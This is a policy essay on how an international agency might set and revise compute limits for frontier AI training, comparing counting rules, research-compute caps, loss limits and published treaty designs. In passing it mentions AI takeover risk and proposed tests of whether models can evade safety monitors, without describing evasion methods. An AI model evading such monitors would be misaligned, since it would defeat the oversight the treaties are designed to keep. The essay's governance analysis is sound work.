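Developers also use existing models to write training data for new ones. Suppose the limit is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and a developer spends 2 × 10²⁷ generating data and 3 × 10²⁷ training a model on it. The run exceeds the limit only if generation counts. If the developer then trains five models on the same data, inspectors need to know whether to count all of the generation toward each model or only a fifth of it. With a fifth, each model comes to 3.4 × 10²⁷, which is under the limit, so a developer could train spare models to lower the total for each one. Counting all of the generation toward each model prevents this, although it counts the same operations five times.

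Distillation means training one model to imitate the outputs of another. Imitating abilities takes much less compute than discovering them, so the student's own training compute is a poor measure of what it can do. Inspectors could add the teacher's compute to the student's, but then training a small model for mobile phones would count as a frontier run. If they ignored the teacher's compute, a developer could train a model right up to the limit, distil it into a fresh one, and use a second full allowance on reinforcement learning for the copy. Continued training of an old model is easier to handle, because its parameters carry over and inspectors can keep a running total of compute. Nesov guesses that one of Anthropic's 2026 models came from a mixture of continued training and distillation from a larger model. If he is right, these difficult cases already arise in ordinary practice.

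A ceiling on the largest run doesn't restrict a laboratory's experiments. A laboratory tests many ideas in runs far below the limit and uses the best ones to make its next large run more efficient. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that delaying only the large runs lets unused software improvements pile up. These could produce a sudden burst of progress when someone approves a large run, and a rival could steal them in the meantime. Covering the experiments would require a different kind of limit, on a company's research as a whole.

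### Auditing a company's research compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed such a limit on 17 November. Under the proposal, companies would move computing power out of "capabilities" work, meaning anything that helps make AI more capable, and into serving customers and safety research. Each company would log every job on its chips, with the hours used, the person responsible, and the code and data involved. It would convert different chips to a common unit, sort the jobs using AI and human reviewers, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals. The company would also pick about thirty projects at random from those it had labelled as non-capabilities work, weighted by compute, and describe them so that outsiders could judge the labels.

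In Larsen and Dean's worked example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on serving customers. On their blog, where they presented the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimated that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. They thought a year was most likely too short to prevent AI from taking over, and wanted governments to use the time to set up something more durable.

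Under this scheme, generating training data, practising on problems and running small experiments all count, and nobody has to decide which model the compute used for shared data should be counted against. Instead, auditors have to decide what a piece of research is for. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that still slows progress when companies relabel their work, and that reasonable experts would mostly apply in the same way. They point out that one could count everything an AI company does. They prefer to leave some room for safety research and outside customers, but they would count doubtful cases and ignore work that uses very little compute. They would be willing to count narrow safety research and product development too if these proved too hard to separate from the rest.

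Dean and Larsen concede that their basic procedure could not withstand a company determined to get round it. Without explicitly lying, the company might use computing power outside the audited system or file capabilities research under another heading. They argue that further auditing measures could hold the error to about 6% even under heavy pressure. How serious that is depends on what the 6% is a percentage of. If it is 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reports using 15%, the most the cap allows, could really be using 21%, which is 40% over the cap. If it is 6% of the reported figure, the true share would be below 16%. The 6% estimate rests on argument, and they say they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the proposal.

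Some of the inspection methods may be tested without a treaty. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company allocates its compute and announces plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, with access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. Treaty inspectors would need similar access to companies that had not invited them, in countries that might not trust them. Their job would also be harder than enforcing a complete ban on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, explains that checking whether training stayed below some number of FLOP is arguably harder than checking that chips only run approved models. However, a FLOP limit allows some training to continue.

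A cap on the share of a company's compute used for capabilities is also a weak limit on growth. A company that went from 64% to 15% would cut its capabilities compute by about three quarters, but that compute would return to its original level once the company's total stock had grown 4.3-fold. An allowance in absolute amounts avoids this problem but requires a separate starting figure for each company or state.

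A treaty could fix the main categories and the principle that doubtful cases count toward the allowance, and leave samples and conversion rates to the inspectors. A ruling on whether a new training method counts at all is harder to call technical, because it could free or forbid a large part of a laboratory's work. An inspection-only AI agency would have to leave such rulings to a separate body, like the Iran deal's Joint Commission, and that body would have to meet often.

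### The baseline, the division and the exemptions

Negotiators can write the baseline into the treaty as a number, but they would have little information for choosing it, because most laboratories keep their training compute secret. They could instead define it as the largest run that inspectors verify for a named year. The inspectors would then be establishing a fact that states had agreed beforehand to accept. But if the named year were still to come, developers would have a strong incentive to rush through a very large run before it ended. If the year were already over, inspectors would have to rely on whatever records the companies had kept.

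Whether states need to divide the allowance depends on what it limits. A ceiling on single training runs can be the same for everyone, provided that inspectors count all the compute used to train a model, wherever the chips are, so that two companies cannot evade the ceiling by each training half of it. If the allowance limits total research compute, states have to divide it among themselves. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American advantage over China in AI compute at nine to one. If the United States has 90 units and China has 10, capping research at 15% of each country's compute would allow them 13.5 and 1.5 units. An allowance of 5 units each would eliminate the American lead in research compute, and dividing the allowance by population would give China about four times as much as the United States.

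Parrack adds that a country with more compute can run more AI researchers, carry out more experiments in parallel and put more AI to work across its economy. A ceiling on single runs would restrict none of this, so it would look even-handed but leave much of the American advantage in place. The United States would probably prefer it for that reason, and China would have grounds to ask for a limit on total compute. No inspectorate could settle this as a technical matter, and neither government is likely to leave it to a council that might outvote it. The treaty itself would have to set each country's share, or a rule for calculating it.

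Exemptions raise fewer difficulties when they cover whole classes, such as models that only forecast the weather. The most useful exemption lets inspectors ignore runs below a certain size, but it is hard to keep that size fixed. Anthropic supported California's AI safety law SB 53 with a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers, as IT之家 reported. McCandlish said that the higher figure alone could miss some strong models, and that the lower one might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently. If inspectors could also let one laboratory exceed the limit for a promising safety project, they would be changing a state's obligations, and rival governments would want a say. An exemption for military training runs is the most likely to make the limit ineffective, because any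 large run could take place under a defence contract.

### Schedules, reviews and emergencies

A treaty can set the yearly factor many years ahead, much as the Iran deal set dated limits on uranium. Lifland calls this an unconditional restriction, because it applies whatever happens. A conditional restriction depends on something stated in advance, such as whether a model has reached a given level of capability. An inspection-only agency can run one if the condition is measurable. Lifland also describes "quasi-conditional" pacing, in which someone adjusts the restriction after looking at how things are going, and only a rule-setter can do this.

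A yearly review may be too slow because AI progress has not always been gradual. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line with one bend to OpenAI's figures for the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. In their fit, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. A conference that set the yearly factor in January 2026 would have relied on the slower trend and might have had to wait a year to correct the factor.

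A council with an emergency power could freeze the limit within days, but the evidence for an emergency may be poor at the time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that OpenAI's curve got its shape from the way the company measured it. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that it had little test data. A treaty could remove the need for judgement by making the freeze automatic whenever inspectors measure a jump of a stated size. An automatic freeze could not cover an accident that nobody had imagined, and some published draft agreements provide for emergency powers.

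### Why a fixed number goes out of date

The case for an agency that can change the yearly factor has three premises:

1. States adopt the limit to slow the growth of AI capability, and they count operations only as a stand-in.
2. The capability that developers get from each operation keeps rising, at a rate nobody can predict well.
3. Amending a treaty takes longer than it takes for that rise to defeat the limit.

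If all three are true, someone must be able to change the number without waiting for every state to ratify the change. The argument for giving the agency that power also requires that states voting together would be too slow or too divided.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since the proposals exist because people fear what the systems can do. The rest of the argument would not apply to a government that only wanted to save electricity.

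On the second premise, laboratories and outside researchers largely agree that efficiency is rising quickly. Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, although he still called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. A result that took 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP one year would then take 10²⁶ the next. To see what this does to an allowance, multiply the two:

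effective compute = raw compute × algorithmic efficiency

If the treaty lets raw compute double each year while efficiency rises sixfold a year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year. To limit effective compute to doubling each year, the treaty would have to set g at 2/6, which would cut raw compute to a third of the previous year's level. Effective compute in the table is relative to the starting year.

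| Year | Raw limit in FLOP, g = 2 | Effective compute, g = 2 | Raw limit in FLOP, g = 1/3 | Effective compute, g = 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 1 |
| 1 | 1 × 10²⁷ | 12 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 10²⁷ | 144 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 4 |
| 3 | 4 × 10²⁷ | 1,728 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 8 |

Without any limit, fivefold growth in raw compute and sixfold growth in efficiency would multiply effective compute by 30 a year, or about 4.9 doublings. An allowance with g at 2 would reduce this to 3.6 doublings. That would slow development by only about a quarter, even though yearly growth in raw compute would fall from fivefold to twofold. Even under a fixed ceiling on raw compute, efficiency gains would still multiply effective compute by six each year.

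By the third year of the stricter schedule, inspectors would be looking for runs of 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which about 1,900 of Nvidia's older A100 chips could complete in a year. Such projects would be a small fraction of the size of today's largest. Compute appealed to regulators because big runs were hard to hide, and this advantage shrinks as the limit falls. backslashN drew a similar conclusion from Anthropic's disclosure, worrying that computing clusters too small to monitor may soon be able to train dangerous models, or already can. Nesov replied that the disclosure covered only "most" of Anthropic's models, so the strongest may have used more compute, and that the danger depends on how much compute the worrying capabilities need.

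The rate matters as much as the direction. If negotiators fixed g at 1/3 and efficiency turned out to rise only threefold a year, effective compute would not grow at all. If efficiency rose tenfold a year, effective compute would grow 37-fold in three years instead of the intended eightfold. The rate of efficiency growth may well change. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that growth in the best score on its capabilities index accelerated by 90% in April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. McCandlish expects progress to speed up again as AI takes over more algorithm research, even if training runs hardly grow.

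The third premise has the most historical support. The London Amendment to the Montreal Protocol took 26 months to enter into force after its adoption, and many people regard the ozone treaty as a model of speed. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, it would rise almost fiftyfold in that time. An amendment would have to take effect exceptionally quickly to keep up, and the state with the leading developer would still have to ratify it.

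### Limiting loss instead of compute

One way to avoid revising the number is to limit something that already reflects better algorithms. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued for a measure based on how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the model gives a probability to each token, a word or part of a word, in text it has not seen. The loss over N tokens is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p

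where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to the power L, so the two measures carry the same information. At a loss of 0.7, a model typically gives the right token a probability of about one half.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes Pachocki, who expected further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7 on OpenAI's measure but did not know what they would be. He suggested that one possible milestone for lifting the first limit would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

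In reply, Kaplan pointed to OpenAI's three models with nearly equal losses and to Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which also had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, about 0.876 against 0.90, yet it scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit between those two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one. Faisal quotes Kaplan as saying that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains that developers under such a limit might also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own, or spend the time looking for better training methods.

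Kaplan would replace the single limit with several measures, including a score for the finished model, direct tests of whether it can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. These give a fuller picture of the danger but would be much harder to write into a treaty, because two governments would find it harder to agree on how far AI had accelerated a laboratory's research than on whether a run used 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

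Loss is also hard to compare between models. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If a sentence has a total loss of 20, a model that splits it into 20 tokens has a loss of 1 per token, and an equally good model that splits it into 25 has a loss of 0.8. OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard, but someone would still have to choose the adjustment and the test data. Larsen and colleagues add that inspectors may struggle to tell whether an unusual tokeniser or training objective is an evasion or an honest change of method.

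States would therefore still have to choose between mandates if they limited loss. A loss limit doesn't need adjusting as pretraining improves, but somebody has to decide when laboratories have reached the milestone that lifts it. Inspectors can do this if the treaty defines a clear test. But the milestones under discussion, such as an adequate understanding of how an AI system behaves, require scientific judgement, and whoever makes that judgement decides whether laboratories may build the next generation of models.

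A deployment lag is easier to specify. A company could use only models at least some number of months old for its AI research, and that period would not need recalculating as training became more efficient. elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, rate compute caps as similarly good or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The cap would slow research immediately, while the lag would have more lasting effects. Lifland warns that inspectors would still need to account for all of a company's chips, since it could run its newest model on undeclared ones.

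### Whether the agency has to be the one to revise it

A treaty could contain a formula that adjusts itself. If states want effective compute to double each year, they could ratify

g = 2 / e

where e is the factor by which efficiency rose in the previous year. The agency would measure e and publish the new limit, and its mandate would still be inspection-only. ICAO's emissions scheme works a little like this, since an airline's bill follows automatically from the year's traffic, but the airline's emissions are something people know how to measure.

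Efficiency has no single value, because it can vary with the size of the run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model for each token, cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵. If this were the year's only advance, the formula would let raw compute grow 1.8-fold on the first measurement and would halve it on the second. An official who chose the size of the test would in effect choose the limit. Developers would also have the best data and could keep a higher limit by hiding their improvements. A formula can still work if the treaty also fixes the test, but the test may then go out of date.

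The other alternative is a yearly conference of the parties that votes on g, as the parties to the Montreal Protocol vote on its schedules. This is still rule-setting, but it answers the argument from delay without giving officials any power over the number. Its main weakness is that it is slow. If the treaty copied the Protocol's six months' notice before a vote and wait of about eight months afterwards, efficiency would rise about eightfold between a proposal and its effect. Negotiators could shorten both periods. They could also choose a strict default, under which the limit falls each year unless the conference votes to relax it, so that a deadlock would leave the limit tight.

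So far the example has assumed that efficiency keeps rising sixfold a year whatever happens to compute. Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap might slow algorithmic progress too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Cutting research compute to a third while labour stays the same would slow progress to (1/3)^0.45, or about 61%, of its normal pace. If efficiency normally rises sixfold a year, it would then rise about threefold. States could then hold effective compute to a doubling each year with a g of 2/3 instead of 1/3.

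This objection to the worked example is strong only if the treaty limits research compute. If the treaty capped only the largest training run, laboratories could go on experimenting as before, and might even move chips from training to experiments. Ideas that pay off only at large scale would be harder to test. Davidson accepts that there are many of these, but expects them to slow runaway software progress only slightly. Labour can also make up for lost compute. In Greenblatt's model, about 2.5 times as much labour would offset a cut in compute to one third, and AI agents now supply some of that labour. Dean and Larsen's counting rule includes a company's own use of AI for capabilities research, so it would cover those agents, whereas a narrower rule would miss them.

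The agency that can cut the allowance when algorithms improve can also raise it when a large developer complains. ICAO's first change to its emissions baseline relaxed it. Loosening could do more damage with AI than it did with aviation. Larsen and colleagues point out that almost every way of slowing AI builds up something that companies can use later. Unused training methods accumulate under a limit on loss, while compute reallocation leaves companies with chips they can switch back to research. If a council loosened the allowance for one year, several years' worth of progress might follow in a few months. Larsen and colleagues still think a temporary slowdown can be worthwhile, particularly if the limit is lifted gradually.

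A treaty could let the council lower g by its own vote but require the parties' agreement to raise it. States would worry about cuts they could not reverse, and some would refuse to join without a lower bound. Bounds are a sensible compromise, but they have to be wide to cover the uncertainty about efficiency. If the council could set g anywhere from 1/3 to 2 and the limit started at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a government ratifying the treaty would know only that the limit in three years would be between 1.9 × 10²⁵ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a more than two-hundredfold range.

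## Which mandate the published designs give the agency

A council that could set the yearly factor anywhere from 1/3 to 2 would hold great power, so a treaty would have to settle who sits on it, how it votes and what happens when it cannot agree. Most published designs for an international AI body cover inspecting data centres or withholding chips in detail but are vague about who may change a limit once states have ratified it. The main exception is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that has long warned that superintelligent AI could kill everyone. It sets out the articles of a treaty, with a commentary on each.

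### A halt under two governments

Scher and colleagues want governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks, until researchers can build it safely. They think this could take decades. Their treaty is therefore a halt, with a limit that does not rise from year to year. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, one five-hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁶ used as a starting point in earlier examples. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and smaller ones do not. The treaty separately bans adding more than 10²³ FLOP of training to a finished model, which would stop developers from greatly improving older models whose parameters are already public.

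The limit is deliberately low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 had taken about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, and a limit set too high may allow a catastrophe before anyone lowers it. They call their figures guesses that need further study.

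Two bodies would run the treaty. The Executive Council starts with two members, the United States and China. It acts by consensus, so the existing rule stays if either opposes a change. It may invite other governments into its debates and could admit more members later. The Coalition Technical Body does the daily work under a Director-General whom the Council appoints for four years, and either Council member can veto the Technical Body's decisions. Scher and colleagues kept the Council small because any agreement needs both countries, and because a treaty is quicker to change when fewer governments have to agree.

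Subject to those vetoes, the technical body can do much more than inspect. It proposes new thresholds and keeps a list of permitted training methods, and runs above 10²² FLOP may use no others. It can exempt activities such as medical AI or self-driving cars, even above the ban threshold, and it can pause a run that shows worrying abilities. For each run between the two thresholds, an American and a Chinese inspector must be at the site and approve in writing, and either may refuse. A French laboratory could therefore not train a model with 10²³ FLOP unless Washington and Beijing both agreed.

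Whether this agency sets rules depends on the state. A changed threshold would bind India or France without their fresh consent, so for them the mandate is rule-setting. For the United States and China, the agency is close to inspection-only, because no change could last against the wishes of either and each would have expressly approved it by its vote on the Council. Taiwan's factories make most of the world's AI chips, and Scher and colleagues suggest that it declare itself bound without joining, as it has done with the NPT. Taiwan would then be following limits that China could veto, without having a veto of its own.

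The division of labour also differs from the IAEA's. The technical body maintains the limits, while the United States and China continue to gather intelligence and verify compliance themselves alongside it. Such an agency might matter more for maintaining the rules than for inspecting compliance.

### Thirty days without approval

Article III gives the Director-General one power that does not require the Council's prior approval. Where "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General may immediately change the training thresholds, the size of the chip clusters that states must declare, or the boundaries of forbidden research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

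Suppose someone publishes a training method that cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. Scher and colleagues cite that figure as an estimate for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and equate it to about two years of ordinary progress. The Director-General could lower the ban's threshold from 10²⁴ to about 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP the same day, and laboratories would have to stop any larger runs. If China then declined to approve the change, the threshold would return to 10²⁴ FLOP after thirty days, even though the new method would still be publicly available.

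The article doesn't specify whether a Council member can veto an emergency change before the thirty days are up. The commentary suggests so, since it expects the technical body's rapid decisions to survive a veto by any member. If that is right, the emergency power binds the United States and China only as long as neither objects. The article also doesn't prevent the Director-General from reissuing the same change on the thirty-first day. The Council can recall a Director-General who does this, but if recall needs consensus like its other decisions, a Director-General who had angered only one of the two governments would keep the job.

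The precedents are also weaker here than elsewhere in the draft. For numerical limits, Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which capped the size of warships, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, and the 1991 START treaty on nuclear arsenals. Governments wrote those numbers into the treaties themselves, and no official could change them overnight. The commentary models the Council on a nuclear Board of Governors, evidently the IAEA's, but that board does not need consensus. The Director-General more closely resembles the narcotics board, which sets estimates for governments that file none, although that board works to a yearly calendar. Scher and colleagues note that precedents show only that governments can agree to a mechanism, not that it will work, and they cite none for the thirty-day power.

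It is still a sensible response to emergencies, in which officials have to decide on poor evidence. They can act within hours, and the governments concerned make the final decision. But thirty days may be too short to find out whether a new method is dangerous.

### Forbidding research to protect the number

Scher and colleagues know that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date. They use an older estimate of algorithmic progress, under which the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. The ban threshold would then have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² FLOP after three years to hold capability constant. After a little over four years it would reach 10²² FLOP, the level below which nobody monitors training. Under the newer estimate of sixfold a year, it would reach that level in about two and a half years.

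The proposed treaty would slow algorithmic progress by forbidding research that makes general AI more capable. Governments would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to such research. They concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but they see no alternative, because better algorithms would eventually make ordinary home computers dangerous.

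If the ban on research worked, the agency would rarely need to change the threshold, which would remove much of the case for a rule-setting mandate. But the ban also requires someone to set rules, such as whether a paper on more efficient memory in neural networks falls inside the boundary. The draft lets the Director-General move that boundary for thirty days at a time. Many governments would probably find it easier to let officials adjust the threshold than to let them decide what scientists may study.

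Scher and colleagues acknowledge other drawbacks. The world would forgo useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections could leak secrets, and a government could misuse the controls to oppress its own people. They argue that racing to superintelligence carries greater risks, including a worse concentration of power. The objection that countries may not sign is harder for them to answer. The London think tank Chatham House judges enforceable agreements politically untenable for both the United States and China at present, partly because China cannot accept outside access to confidential model weights and training processes. Article IV of the proposed treaty requires developers to show inspectors all their training code and data before a monitored run, and to hand over copies of the model on request. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will does not yet exist, and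 propose to build up to the full treaty in stages.

### If the thresholds were meant to rise

Negotiators could not turn this halt into a growth allowance just by keeping the same institutions and replacing the 10²⁴ FLOP limit with a rising one, such as a limit that starts at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and doubles every year.

An automatic allowance would reverse the effect of a veto. Under the halt, a deadlocked Council leaves the ban in place, so a government that wants larger models has to persuade the other. If the limit rose automatically, it would keep rising during a deadlock, and a government that had become alarmed would have to persuade the other to stop it. Negotiators could avoid this by requiring a vote for each year's increase. But either government could then demand a concession on trade or Taiwan for its vote, or freeze the limit whenever that suited it, perhaps as early as their first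 serious quarrel.

The emergency power would also be much weaker. A frontier training run takes months, so a developer that had to stop on the first day of an emergency could resume a month later and lose little. A freeze that lasted until the Council voted to lift it would be stronger, but it would let the Director-General and one government together stop the other country's industry indefinitely.

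A list of permitted methods makes sense when the purpose is to keep methods as they are. Under an allowance, laboratories would keep developing new methods, and adding just one to the list could raise capability more than a year's growth in compute would. Whoever controlled the list would then control the pace of development at least as much as whoever set g.

The draft also presumes that anyone who trains over the limit without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. With a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP this is harsh but workable, since few developers would cross it by accident. Under an allowance, developers would train right up to the limit, and a disagreement over a few per cent in the compute count would lead to an accusation of trying to build superintelligence.

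But inspection would get easier. The draft requires declaration of any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips or their equivalent. A cluster of 16 would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. With a limit of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a cluster of 8,000 would take the same time to reach the limit.

### Certifying national regulators

In other designs, national governments write most of the rules and an international body judges the result. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national regimes. Each national regulator would require companies to report large training runs, assess their risks beforehand and perhaps, in time, obtain permission. A separate Secure Chips Agreement would prevent countries from importing the most advanced chips unless the Agency had certified their regime.

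The pairing of an agency with a chip agreement copies the IAEA and the NPT, but the NPT contains the promise that the IAEA checks, whereas the chip agreement mainly supplies the penalty for non-compliance. The standards would come from international AI summits, and the agency would help develop them and monitor compliance. As long as governments make the final decision on those standards, Belfield's agency is an inspector. If the agency could revise them itself, a country would have to follow each revision or lose its supply of chips. That would be a strong form of rule-setting, even though no treaty obliged the country to comply.

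Belfield thinks chips are a better point of control than nuclear goods. Each nuclear item under export control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. He also expects training runs to become even easier to notice. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which he considers possible by 2030, would need tens of millions of H100-class chips and about five gigawatts of power, and only a handful of companies could afford it.

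Belfield's design has no cap on growth. Systems above a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP get extra scrutiny, and he expected governments to raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few systems. Raising it now looks like the wrong direction. According to McCandlish's December 2026 account of Anthropic's training compute, most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so even the original threshold would not have covered them. Belfield acknowledged that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly.

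Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and others proposed a more forceful version of certification in 2023. An International AI Organization, modelled partly on ICAO, would certify whole jurisdictions instead of companies. Certified states would refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell those states specialised chips. The plan covers only civilian AI, because its supporters expected military arms control to be slower and hoped that civilian rules would serve as practice for it.

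This organisation would have a rule-setting mandate if it could raise its own standards. A government could still decline a standard, as at ICAO, but it would lose trade, whereas an ICAO member often just files a notice. The threat of lost trade works best against small economies. To penalise the United States or China for failing certification, other countries would have to give up products and chips they could hardly replace, so they might well overlook the failure. Excluding military AI would also leave open the largest gap in a compute limit.

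A related design gives one body several functions. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Trager (2024) presents work that he, Lewis Ho and others published in 2023. They proposed an expert commission, joint research projects and a governance organisation that would set standards, help governments to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. They compared such institutions to ICAO, the IAEA and the Financial Action Task Force, a group of governments that writes rules against money laundering and publicly lists countries that fall short. Those three bodies have very different powers over their members, so the comparison does not show which mandate the new organisation would have. Trager also acknowledges that the commission would have little scientific research on advanced AI to draw on. A council that wanted to change a compute limit would have the same problem.

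In March 2025 Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten proposed a "conditional AI safety treaty" that would set a compute threshold and require audits above it. A network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Unless the treaty defined unacceptable risk very precisely, the institutes would in effect set the limit on development case by case. Their judgement might adapt better than a fixed threshold, but developers would find it harder to predict.

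Both this treaty and Belfield's agency rely on cooperation between the safety institutes. Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, doubts that this cooperation is strong enough to support them. He notes that the US government nearly closed its own institute by accident, and finds it hard to believe that Washington sees the network as a place for meaningful agreements. He is also sceptical of building institutions in advance more generally, because the AI summits have not delivered one and the G7 is too divided. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* goes further and defends today's scattered efforts as better suited to a new and complicated subject. That may be true of most AI policy, but it is less convincing for a compute limit, because separate bodies with separate counting rules could not tell a developer whether a run was legal.

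### AI 2040 and the missing procedure

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, presents its recommended design, Plan A, as a story. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race, and they put off superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Each country can destroy the other's AI chips if it is willing to lose its own, an arrangement that *AI 2040* calls mutually assured compute destruction.

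The scenario comes closer than the other designs to a growth allowance. A group of governments called the Consortium holds back better algorithms and lets most progress come from more compute, which would make compute a more reliable measure of capability. According to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on a podcast episode about the plan, nations later cap growth at one doubling a year through a cap-and-trade scheme for compute. The doubling seems to refer to the economy, which grows by about 85% a year in the scenario, and not to the largest training run. Tradable permits could still help divide an allowance. Governments would have to agree on the total and on who got the first permits, but companies could then trade them.

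The scenario does not give the Consortium a voting rule, but the Consortium generally bans a practice if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. In 2031, for example, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but American regulators want to ban it, partly because nobody could fully test such a system before releasing it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

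The main objection in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the scenario, is that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. The critique argues that international agreements are supposed to narrow what governments have to fight about, as the World Trade Organization does with its dispute procedure. Two governments are unlikely to put their economies at each other's mercy without knowing how they would settle a disagreement short of destruction. The critique also doubts that the gap is an oversight, because any procedure that suited Washington would tend not to suit Beijing, and neither would want a third country to cast the deciding vote. One of the scenario's creators replied that they had debated how much structure to include, would welcome a better idea, and thought that even muddling through case by case, with full transparency, would improve on the present.

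The critic has the stronger argument. Under the MIRI treaty, two leaders would still have to make the telephone call, but everyone would know that the existing rule would stay in force if the call failed. In the 2031 episode, nobody could say whether the Chinese company was free to continue while the leaders argued. That uncertainty is dangerous when the ultimate sanction is the destruction of both sides' data centres.

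Readers of the scenario also disagreed over algorithms. One wanted governments to stop researchers from publishing new methods, much as Scher and colleagues propose. A member of the AI Futures Project answered that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems were safe. Another commenter preferred to restrict the supply of compute heavily and let algorithms improve at the slower pace that resulted, which he thought could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That version would depend most on the compute limit, and therefore on whoever could change it. The AI Futures Project is open to alternatives to Plan A. Dean and Larsen, two of its members, would use the year gained by their compute cap to set up either Plan A or a long halt like MIRI's.

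### Whether restraint pays after the number changes

In November 2026 the legal scholars Craig Martin and Michael Kelly argued in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both the United States and China, even without goodwill. In the sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and independently audit. The agency would need this kind of verification whether it inspects or sets rules.

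NIPP, an American defence policy institute, instead thinks that China, being behind in models and chips, gains by slowing everyone else down while it speeds up. In its criticism of official American and Chinese statements from July 2025, NIPP says that applying arms control's "count-and-cap verification logic" to a general-purpose technology is a category error, because the real competition is over industrial inputs. But chips are industrial inputs, and a compute limit would count them. NIPP's point about incentives is stronger, because if China would gain more by breaking a cap than by keeping it, inspectors could prove the breach without preventing it.

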